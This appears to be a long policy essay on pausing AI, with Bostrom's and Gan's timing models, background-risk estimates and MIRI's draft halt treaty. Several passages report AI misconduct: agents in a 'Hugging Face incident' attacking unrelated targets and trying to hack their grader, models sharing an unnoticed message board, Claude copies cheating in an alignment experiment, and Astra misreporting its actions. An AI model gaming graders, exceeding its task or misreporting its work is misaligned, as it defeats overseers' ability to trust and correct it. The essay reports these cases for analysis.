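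### Learning from the systems themselves

Engineers usually get a complicated machine right by building one, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. Opponents of the 2023 letter argued that alignment research also depends on this feedback, and that a pause would cut it off. Researchers would have had to keep working with models like GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, which already did more or less what users wanted. They might then have gone back to theorising, as they did before 2020, when they had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. Much of that earlier work turned out to have little bearing on the systems companies later built.

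The objection that a pause can come too early to make AI safer was reasonable in 2023 but is weak now. Amodei calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" for safety research. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The newsletter writer thezvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack. Researchers could learn a great deal from that case without building anything more powerful. The objection still applies to dangerous behaviour that will appear only in stronger models.

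Stronger models can also do some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* tested this on the problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0% meant that the student did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant that it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Copies of Claude then worked for a combined 800 hours over five more days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

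The copies also cheated in ways that Anthropic had not expected. Its researchers concluded that AI can already do useful alignment work when there is a clear way to score the result, and that designing good tests is becoming the main difficulty. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests of common alignment failures. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains from the first experiment vanished in production. The copies had found a much better method using small models, but it did not carry over.

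### Why a late pause might be worth more

Bostrom expects safety research to advance at different speeds before and after a dangerous system exists. In Phase 1, before anyone can build AGI, progress is moderate because researchers have only weaker systems to study and do not know exactly how AGI will work. Phase 2 begins once a developer could deploy AGI but waits. Researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their research, which brings a burst of progress that Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". Progress slows again as they run out of easy problems.

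Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% at the start of Phase 2. The lengths below roughly follow Bostrom's, but the percentages are invented for illustration.

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Fall in the remaining risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: very rapid progress | 3 months | 30% in total | 14% |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 40% | 8.4% |
| 2c: about as fast as Phase 1 | 3 years | 10% a year | 6.1% |
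| 2d: very slow progress | No limit | 2% a year | 6.0% after one more year |

The first 15 months remove 11.6 percentage points of risk, and the next three years remove only 2.3. If developers had instead paused for 15 months during Phase 1, with progress at 10% a year, the risk would have fallen from 20% to about 17.5%.

Bostrom's simplest model also shows when to stop waiting, if only the lifespans of people now alive count. Let *p* be the risk from launching now, *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. A little more waiting is worthwhile as long as

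*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. Waiting makes sense throughout phase 2b of the example because the risk stays above the 4.5% threshold. Once progress slows to 10% a year, the threshold rises to about 19%, so the best pause ends after 15 months. People who also count future generations would wait longer, but they would still get most of the benefit in those first months.

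Developers can also use a late pause to find out whether the system is safe. In another version of the model, they do not know the initial risk, and they run a test each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom admits that such tests could not easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, though they could identify a very unsafe system.

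He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. But this works only if developers can stop when they get there. A company with a lead of a few months cannot take a 15-month pause without help from its rivals or the government. There may also be little time to react. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, expects that once AI research is fully automated, advances that used to take three to six months will happen at least every 24 hours. If he is even roughly right, a government that stopped a month late might miss the period it had been waiting for.

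### What a month is worth

Gan offers a formula for when a short pause lowers the risk, using the 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month's pause is

*v* = *mA* − *w*.

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of standing still for a month with the present model. At the start of takeoff, *m* is 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. *A* is 1.386, the equivalent of a 75% chance of catastrophe, and *w* is about 0.002. So

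*v* = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

At first, the benefit of waiting is about fifty times the loss. This ratio falls during takeoff because there is less danger ahead to prevent and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep. Waiting stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. About two-thirds of the hazard is still to come then, but the loss from waiting has risen to around 0.08 a month, more than thirty times what it was at the start. If the company gives its capability researchers' chips to safety research during the pause, waiting remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its chips to customers, waiting is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

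Gan chose the value of *m* so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for strict regulation. The resulting figures are therefore not evidence that safety research works this well. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

Gan's formula seems to contradict Bostrom, since it makes the first month the best time to pause. Part of the explanation is that they start counting at different points. Gan's takeoff begins when AI can do all of an AI company's software engineering, so a pause in its first month would still come long after the one proposed in 2023. The basic version of the model also assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff and that its findings never go out of date. Gan then relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the capability researchers'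 chips go to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
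| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting until month 9.2 is best only when stronger models make safety research much more productive and many of the lessons from weaker models no longer apply. Anthropic's experiment gives some support to both conditions, because Claude did far better than the human researchers and its method then failed to carry over. But one experiment on small models cannot show whether the real figures are close to a threefold gain in productivity and a loss of half the earlier lessons.

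Even when both conditions hold, starting at once is only about three percentage points worse than starting at the ideal time. A government unsure of the best date might therefore prefer to start too early rather than too late, at least once takeoff has begun. Waiting becomes harder if the government also wants to limit the danger in each month. With a monthly hazard limit of 0.15, under the conditions in the last row of the table, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 would work. If it started earlier, a year of research would not protect people enough from the final models, and if it started later, the company would already have exceeded the limit.

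A pause years before takeoff would be nearly harmless because the models would still be weak. But it would do little for safety if almost none of what researchers learned during it applied to the later, dangerous systems.

### If safety research achieves nothing

Even if safety researchers learn nothing that lowers the risk from later models, a complete pause at the start of takeoff could still lower the risk in Gan's model, because chips accumulate during the pause. Steady slowdowns raise the risk in the model because they lengthen the time spent with the most dangerous systems.

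Gan tests two restrictions on AI research. The first limits capability research to 7.7% of the company's computing power instead of half. This slows research to about two-fifths of the speed it would otherwise have, lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30, and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to about 80%. The second lets companies do AI research only with models from 21 months earlier, and raises the chance by 16.8 points, to about 92%. It does more harm because it slows progress most near the end of takeoff, when the models are most dangerous to have around.

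Both increases depend on Gan's assumption that half the danger is state risk. If all the danger came from advancing to stronger models, going slowly would not change the risk unless somebody learned something. Assuming that safety research achieves nothing is also very pessimistic. Gan tried ten other assumptions about how safety research might work. The limit on capability research, combined with a rule reserving a quarter of computing power for safety, lowered the risk under every one, by 15 to 71 points. The rule about older models was less reliable, with effects ranging from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall.

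The AI Futures Project nevertheless worries that a fixed limit on computing power adds most of the extra time too early, while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with alignment. Gan's results suggest that slowing down late could work very well if research becomes more productive, but is riskier than moving chips into safety research early.

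### Warnings that seem to fail

Pausing too early could also weaken political support for a later pause. Bostrom fears that people would decide the first had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Unheeded warnings could have a similar effect if no catastrophe follows.

A year without a catastrophe is strong evidence against a warning only if the warning gave a high chance of one that year. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If none happens, the probability they give to the 5% view should fall only from 50% to about 49%. If the warning had been of a 90% chance, it should fall to about 9%. But few public warnings include a number, and people may remember the experts as having predicted disaster and been wrong.

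The 2023 letter is a test of the ignored warning, since neither a general pause nor a catastrophe followed. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* urged people to avoid "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language that sounded like religion or science fiction (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He regretted that public discussion had since swung towards AI's opportunities, because he thought the real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. This is the pattern Bostrom describes, but it is one man's impression, and people might have become more interested in the opportunities anyway as the products improved.

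Any damage the early warnings did among people in the industry did not last long. The employees' statement and the company heads' calls for a slower pace came within eight months of that essay. Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack seem to have persuaded them, and thezvi reports that many people grew far more alarmed as details of the attack came out. A false alarm matters less once people can see the danger for themselves. But during a short takeoff, there might not be three years to regain their trust.

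Bostrom worried that AI companies would unite to play down the risk, but in 2026 the backlash came from President Trump, who dismissed the risk. Even supporters of restraint avoided the word "pause". Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, said that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave AI advancing much faster than it was then.

There is less evidence about a pause that happens and then looks unnecessary. The biologists' halt to DNA experiments in 1974 led to lasting guidelines, so an early pause does not have to discredit caution. But the biologists chose to stop, and few businesses depended on the work at the time. A government that halted a huge industry for a year and found nothing wrong would probably face much more anger.

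### Practising before it matters

The AI Futures Project would start sharply slowing AI development around the time when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that moment range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then, but they all want to try a moderate slowdown immediately.

A government that waits for the ideal moment to pause AI might miss it. Officials could change their minds, or experts could still be arguing about whether AI had reached the milestone for a pause when it passed a more dangerous one. Slowing AI also takes skill, which an early pause could help people develop. Inspectors need to learn how to check what companies do with their chips, and companies need to learn what they have to publish. A government that had slowed AI once would also find it easier to do again.

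The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a rule that companies use about 5% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. That share is so small that it would not matter much if companies used all of it to make AI more capable. Once the rule worked, the government could raise the share to perhaps 25%. Starting small also eases another of Bostrom's worries, that a hurried law would produce paperwork instead of safety, because officials could correct a bad rule before much depended on it.

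Companies can also commit early to stopping later. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI made similar promises. In August 2026 Senator Sanders quoted all three promises to the companies and told them to stop. OpenAI had just decided that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. thezvi reports that OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but had no interest in an extended pause.

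## How much danger from other sources builds up while AI is delayed?

Even a well-timed pause leaves people exposed to nuclear weapons and to any new diseases or weapons that somebody learns to make in the meantime. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons if it did what people wanted. If he is right, each year without one carries danger that it could have reduced. A long delay could then end in an existential catastrophe even if nobody built dangerous AI.

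The argument that too much caution about AI could end in catastrophe holds only if the background risk is high enough to matter and advanced AI would lower it. Background risk is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from sources other than the advanced AI being delayed. Ordinary deaths from disease and old age during the delay don't count toward it, because they don't threaten humanity's survival.

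### Estimates of the background risk

The best-known estimates are in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord reviewed the research on each danger and judged how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| All natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
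| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin that people can foresee | 1 in 50 |
| Dangers of human origin that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Without AI, they combine to a risk of about 8.7% for the century, or 0.09% a year if the risk is the same every year. Nature, nuclear war and environmental damage together contribute about a third of a percentage point. Nearly all the rest comes from engineered pandemics and from technologies that are immature or unknown.

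The danger probably varies from year to year. If the worst weapons are still decades away, a five-year pause starting now would add less risk than the 0.45 percentage points the average implies, and the same pause in 2070 might add more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats future technologies as the strongest reason to hurry. Only a few governments have been able to build nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology might eventually let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence could help people get through that period.

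The evidence about natural dangers is much better. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the rate is probably below that too. Counting the two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

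Only survivors can look back on a long history, which might make the past seem safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias, and in the simplest one it changed the limits by less than a factor of two. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's worry that a natural disaster might do more damage now, because modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans did not have.

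The same method puts only a weak limit on the risk from weapons. If nuclear bombs had carried a 2.8% chance of causing extinction each year, people would still have had a 10% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945. Our survival therefore cannot rule out a risk thirty times Ord's estimate.

### How far forecasters disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually accurately. The median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 were:

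| Cause | Experts on that danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 6% | 1% |

Subtracting AI's share from the totals leaves about 3% and 0.6%, or roughly 0.04% and 0.008% a year. These figures are approximate because medians don't subtract exactly.

The experts and superforecasters differed a hundredfold on engineered pathogens, and Ord's estimate is three times higher than the experts'. Ord's question was somewhat broader, since he included a collapse from which humanity never recovers, while the tournament counted only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors. But the experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and months of argument barely brought them closer. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a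 track record of predicting extinctions. People may also become experts on a danger because it already alarms them.

Published estimates vary almost as much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's 1 in 30 with a study that called human extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely, though not impossible. To cause extinction, a single disease would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth and kill almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find it more plausible that several pathogens, or a pathogen combined with other disasters, could do so.

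Mirror bacteria might be an exception. These would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on creating them, because the bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

Nuclear war could kill billions of people without killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths, mostly from famine as smoke blocked the sun. Another team predicts much less smoke. Either way, the survivors would be less able to deal with later disasters.

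### How long waiting pays

In 2021 Damon Binder proposed a very simple model of when to launch superintelligence. In Bostrom's summary, a successful launch ends all other existential risks, a failed launch is fatal, and the aim is to maximise the chance of a good future.

Let *h* be the background risk a year and *p* the chance that a launch goes wrong, which safety research lowers at a yearly rate *r*. If people wait *t* years and then launch, their chance of coming through is

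e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at the rate *h*. It raises the second at the rate *rp*/(1 − *p*), because *p* is falling by *rp* a year. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *h*/*r*.

Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of going wrong, and safety research cuts that chance by 10% each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. With Ord's background risk of 0.09% a year, the best time to launch is in about 30 years, when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.8%. The chance of surviving both risks is then 96.5%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. The table shows how this changes with the background risk.

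| Background risk a year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of coming through | Wait that is no better than launching at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% (superforecasters) | 53 years | 0.08% | 99.5% | 2,800 years |
| 0.04% (experts) | 38 years | 0.4% | 98.1% | 560 years |
| 0.09% (Ord) | 30 years | 0.8% | 96.5% | 250 years |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84.4% | 20 years |

If the risk of catastrophe from sources other than AI is above about 2.6% a year, no delay is worthwhile. A 2.6% yearly risk would mean a 93% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, which is far higher than any of these forecasters estimates.

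With Ord's figures, waiting too long is a much smaller mistake than launching too early. A government that waited 50 years instead of 30 would lose one percentage point, while one that launched after 10 years would lose more than four. But if the background risk were 1% a year, too much delay would become a serious danger within a couple of decades.

People who think the background risk is low often think AI is fairly safe too. The superforecasters gave AI only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. If that were the risk from launching now, their figures would imply waiting about 15 years for a gain of less than 0.2 percentage points, so they would have little reason to fear either launching too early or waiting too long.

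The rate of safety progress matters as much as the background risk. If research lowered the AI risk by 2% a year, the best wait with Ord's background risk would be about 76 years, and the chance of survival would be only 89%. If research stopped helping, launching immediately would be best in the model, however dangerous the AI, because a constant background risk eventually kills everyone. That conclusion assumes people could never make the world safer in any other way, which is hard to believe over centuries.

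A government that fears for its own survival may also want to launch sooner than is best for humanity. Suppose it sees a 1% yearly chance that a rival will destroy it, while the yearly risk to humanity is 0.09%. By the same rule, it would launch once the AI risk fell below 8.7%, though humanity would do better to wait until 0.8%. A safety discovery that cut the AI risk from 15% to 8% could therefore do harm by leading such a government to launch decades too early.

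### Would advanced AI lower the background risk?

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch removes every other danger. If it removed only part of the background risk, only that part should count as *h*. If AI removed half of Ord's background risk, the best wait would be only six to seven years longer.

The bigger uncertainty is what AI would do before it became powerful and trustworthy enough to protect everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe ways it could make other dangers worse. Armies could use it to fight more destructive wars, and it could advance biology and other sciences faster than people learned to govern them. Delaying AI might therefore delay the engineered diseases that make up so much of Ord's total. In that case, the background risk during a pause would be lower than his figures suggest, since he was estimating the risks of a century in which AI research continued.

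People can also reduce many of these dangers without superintelligence. Biologists can refuse to make mirror bacteria, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what customers order. Researchers could still use existing models to design vaccines or detect outbreaks during a pause on more capable AI. The background risk supports hurrying only if it includes dangers that these measures would leave in place but a superintelligence would remove.

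An aligned superintelligence could probably help a lot against engineered diseases, since designing a treatment quickly is largely a scientific problem. Whether it could prevent a nuclear war is less clear. It could suggest a compromise or warn leaders that they had misread each other, but the leaders might ignore it, and a country with much better AI than its rival might be more willing to fight.

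### When faster progress lowers the total risk

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more generally in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology can be dangerous. They begin with state risk, where the danger each year depends only on how advanced technology is. For example, people may have to pass through a stage at which they can engineer deadly viruses but not yet stop them. Passing through it twice as fast would halve their time in danger.

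Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the yearly danger at that level and *v* the speed of progress. The total danger over a stretch of development is the sum of *δ*(*A*)/*v* across its levels, so faster progress always makes the total smaller. Faster progress may raise the yearly danger because the dangerous stage comes sooner, but that stage also ends sooner. If technology stops forever while some danger remains, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to returning the world to 1924, which might be safer at first but would make people live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

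A long future is possible in this model only if the yearly danger eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Once people have most of what they want, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The yearly danger could therefore rise and then fall, like pollution in some countries as they grew richer. Discussing an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth can be worthwhile even if it raises the yearly danger, because people spend fewer years at risk before they are rich enough to put safety first.

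In their main example, they set today's danger at about 0.1% a year, close to Ord's figure excluding AI, and the chance of long-run survival at 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump carried more than about a 1.1% risk of catastrophe, it would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks a hurried launch of superintelligence has a 20% chance of going wrong could therefore accept everything in this example and still want to wait.

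The result also changes if the advances themselves are dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, which is the same as step risk. They assume that the yearly danger rises with *v*^*ζ*, where *v* is the speed of development. A given stretch of development takes less time at a higher speed, so its total danger varies with *v*^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 1, as Gan assumes, speed doesn't affect the total. Going faster lowers the total if *ζ* is less than 1 and raises it if *ζ* is more than 1.

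Most real stretches of development probably involve both kinds of risk. Suppose that at today's speed one stretch carries a cumulative hazard of 0.01 from state risk and 0.04 from the advances. These invented numbers illustrate how much depends on *ζ*.

| Speed of progress | Total hazard if danger from advances rises in step with speed (*ζ* = 1) | Total hazard if it rises with the square of speed (*ζ* = 2) |
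|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| Today's | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Half of today's | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| A tenth of today's | 0.140 | 0.104 |

If danger rises in proportion to the speed of AI development, slowing down only adds to the time at risk. If it rises with the square of speed, the safest speed is half of today's, but slowing to a tenth is worse than not slowing at all. In that case, both moving too fast and moving too slowly are dangerous, and nobody can tell which mistake we are closer to making without knowing how the danger varies with speed.

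Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". That rate could still be well below the present one, but some readers have taken the finding as a case against slowing down at all. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, tells executives that risk is something to outrun and that freezing progress guarantees catastrophe, which is true of a permanent freeze in a world that stays dangerous. By contrast, a ten-year pause at Ord's background risk adds about 0.9 percentage points to the total risk.

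### How far the growth argument applies to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse what happens when all technology speeds up or slows down together, but a pause on AI would slow one technology much more than the others. They acknowledge that selective measures, such as encouraging vaccines and discouraging research that makes diseases easier to engineer, can work better than a general change of speed. Anyone who believes advanced AI is unusually dangerous could support a pause in AI and faster progress in almost everything else.

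Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also relies on governments responding sensibly to danger. They give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how advanced technology is. Humanity may survive indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough for safety measures to stay ahead of the danger, but if it grows faster, the danger accumulates without limit and survival becomes impossible. AI could be like this if laws, inspections and public understanding take years to develop however quickly the models improve.

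When governments do respond well, faster progress can be safer even if danger rises somewhat more than in proportion to speed, because it gives them a reason to take stronger precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their model exaggerates this effect, because they assume that one precaution can cover many experiments at once. That is true of checking sewage for new diseases, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

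Critics have doubted that wealth would make the world safe. In a forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that rich countries can fear it as much as poor ones. This objection is serious for AI, since some of the world's richest companies and countries are racing to develop it.

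The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to a summary of the paper, he argued that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now treat technology as the source and believe this answers him. Their argument still depends on governments spending heavily on safety once they can afford to, and they cite work arguing that governments now spend far less than even a fairly short-sighted government should.

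### The dangers of AI that already exists

A pause would leave existing AI models in use. Some, such as Claude Mythos Preview, are already good at hacking, and criminals can download open-weight models that are not far behind. Stronger AI might help defenders repair software faster than attackers could break into it, so a pause could leave people exposed to a danger that AI companies had already created.

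The danger from cyberattacks during a pause depends a lot on whether every developer stops. If only American companies stopped, attackers could eventually download models as good as the ones defenders were using, and defenders would have nothing better. If every developer stopped, defenders could use the strongest existing model to find and fix flaws in important software, and the threat would stay fairly stable instead of growing with every release. But many hospitals and small companies are slow to install updates, and neither a pause nor a better model would change that quickly.

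Biological attacks are hard to defend against because a vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts had not expected AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

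Over a ten-year pause, a 1.5% yearly risk adds up to a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic. An epidemic like that would be a terrible result of leaving the world with today's AI and no better defences, but it would be far from an existential catastrophe. COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

The experts also thought the yearly risk would fall back to 0.4% if synthetic DNA companies were made to screen orders and AI developers put stronger safeguards on their models and kept the weights private. Governments could require both precautions during a pause without waiting for a more capable model. Developers cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, but someone using one of those copies to make a virus would still have to get the DNA.

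## Could enforcing a worldwide halt lead to tyranny or war?

Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would threaten people whether or not anyone restrained AI. A worldwide halt could add another danger, because someone would have to find violators and make them stop. The powers needed to do that might lead to a police state or a war.

The likelihood of tyranny or war depends on what the halt would involve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would put the United States and China in charge.

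### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty caps training at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. It uses Nvidia's H100 as its standard unit for chips.

| What the treaty controls | Rule | How inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Forbidden above 10²⁴ operations, and only with approval above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors approve each run on site, after a review of its code and data |
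| Further training of older models | Forbidden above 10²³ operations | The same |
| Chips | Groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only in declared buildings | Cameras, power measurements, inspectors and perhaps remote off switches |
| Chip factories | No untracked AI chips | Monitoring from the factory to the data centre |
| Research | No work on better general training methods or better AI chips | Interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations |

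Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own enough to require inspection. With that many chips, someone could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty allows for self-driving cars and medical AI.

The research rules go further and would require governments to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching the prohibited work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which would make it possible to track many of the people who matter most.

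Countries that refused to join the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and other countries could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

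### Why its drafters accept the risk

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse, they suggest shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

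Others disagree about which kind of control is more dangerous. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI is moving into ever larger data centres, and warns that power could end up with a few companies, or with AI itself, if nothing changes. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that strict control of AI models could itself create a power imbalance severe enough to destroy society.

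Both fears are reasonable, but comparing a halt only with an unregulated race makes the halt look better than it should. Governments could also slow AI down, or limit what any one company may do with it, without tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reject these options because nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Their argument about tyranny therefore depends partly on their view of alignment.

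### The critics' case

In a 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a worldwide pause was unlikely and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. She referred readers to two other participants, Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope, for details.

Barnett argued that countries would be tempted to break a worldwide halt. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens because a country that refuses to cooperate attracts other countries' money, and a country that refused to cooperate on AI might gain much more. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. Barnett tentatively concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that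 refused to join.

Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if a global pause worked, and the existential risk from misaligned AI at 1% to 2%. On those figures, a halt would do far more harm than good. Scher and colleagues assume at least a 10% chance of extinction. If a halt removed all of that risk, it would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by less than ten percentage points. Nobody has good evidence for how likely either outcome is, and Belrose's estimate doesn't separate permanent tyranny from tyranny that eventually falls.

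### How monitoring could outgrow its purpose

Officials with the power to inspect computers and question scientists may use it for other purposes. A government could call a critic's work restricted research, or use the employment checks to keep dissidents out of jobs. Pope worried that political groups would compete to control any body able to veto AI projects, and that such a body would have an institutional reason never to accept that anyone had solved alignment.

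The draft treaty gives its leaders broad powers. The United States and China could together amend it without any other member's consent. The head of its technical body could immediately widen the definition of restricted research for thirty days if waiting seemed dangerous. Either country could veto an extension, which would help protect it from abuse by the other but would do little to prevent abuses that suit both.

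A police state that grew out of a halt would still depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, because the AI that could replace them would be illegal. The police state would be much more likely to last if its rulers exempted themselves from the ban.

### A military exemption

Armies and intelligence agencies don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. The draft treaty has no general exemption for them, but it allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Real negotiators might have to concede more, and Bostrom fears that an exemption for national security would move AI development into the military.

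The halt would also put thousands of skilled researchers out of work, and governments could easily hire them. After the Second World War, an American programme recruited German rocket engineers, who went on to build missiles for the US Army. Scher and colleagues mention the programme as a precedent for paying scientists to act in a state's interest.

A secret military programme would be more dangerous than a commercial one in some ways. OpenAI told the public that GPT-6.1 Astra had misreported its own actions. A military laboratory would probably keep the same problem secret, and few outsiders could object if its commanders wanted AI that would help them seize power. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, but someone who expected to be tried for treason might not rely on that.

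### From accusation to attack

Secrecy also makes it harder to settle an accusation. Under the draft treaty, officials would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Its accuser could ask for a surprise inspection, but the United States and China would both have to approve it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

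The accuser would then have to rely on its spies. The treaty would let it attack on "credible evidence", subject to a review afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a country that had been attacked might well dispute the justification.

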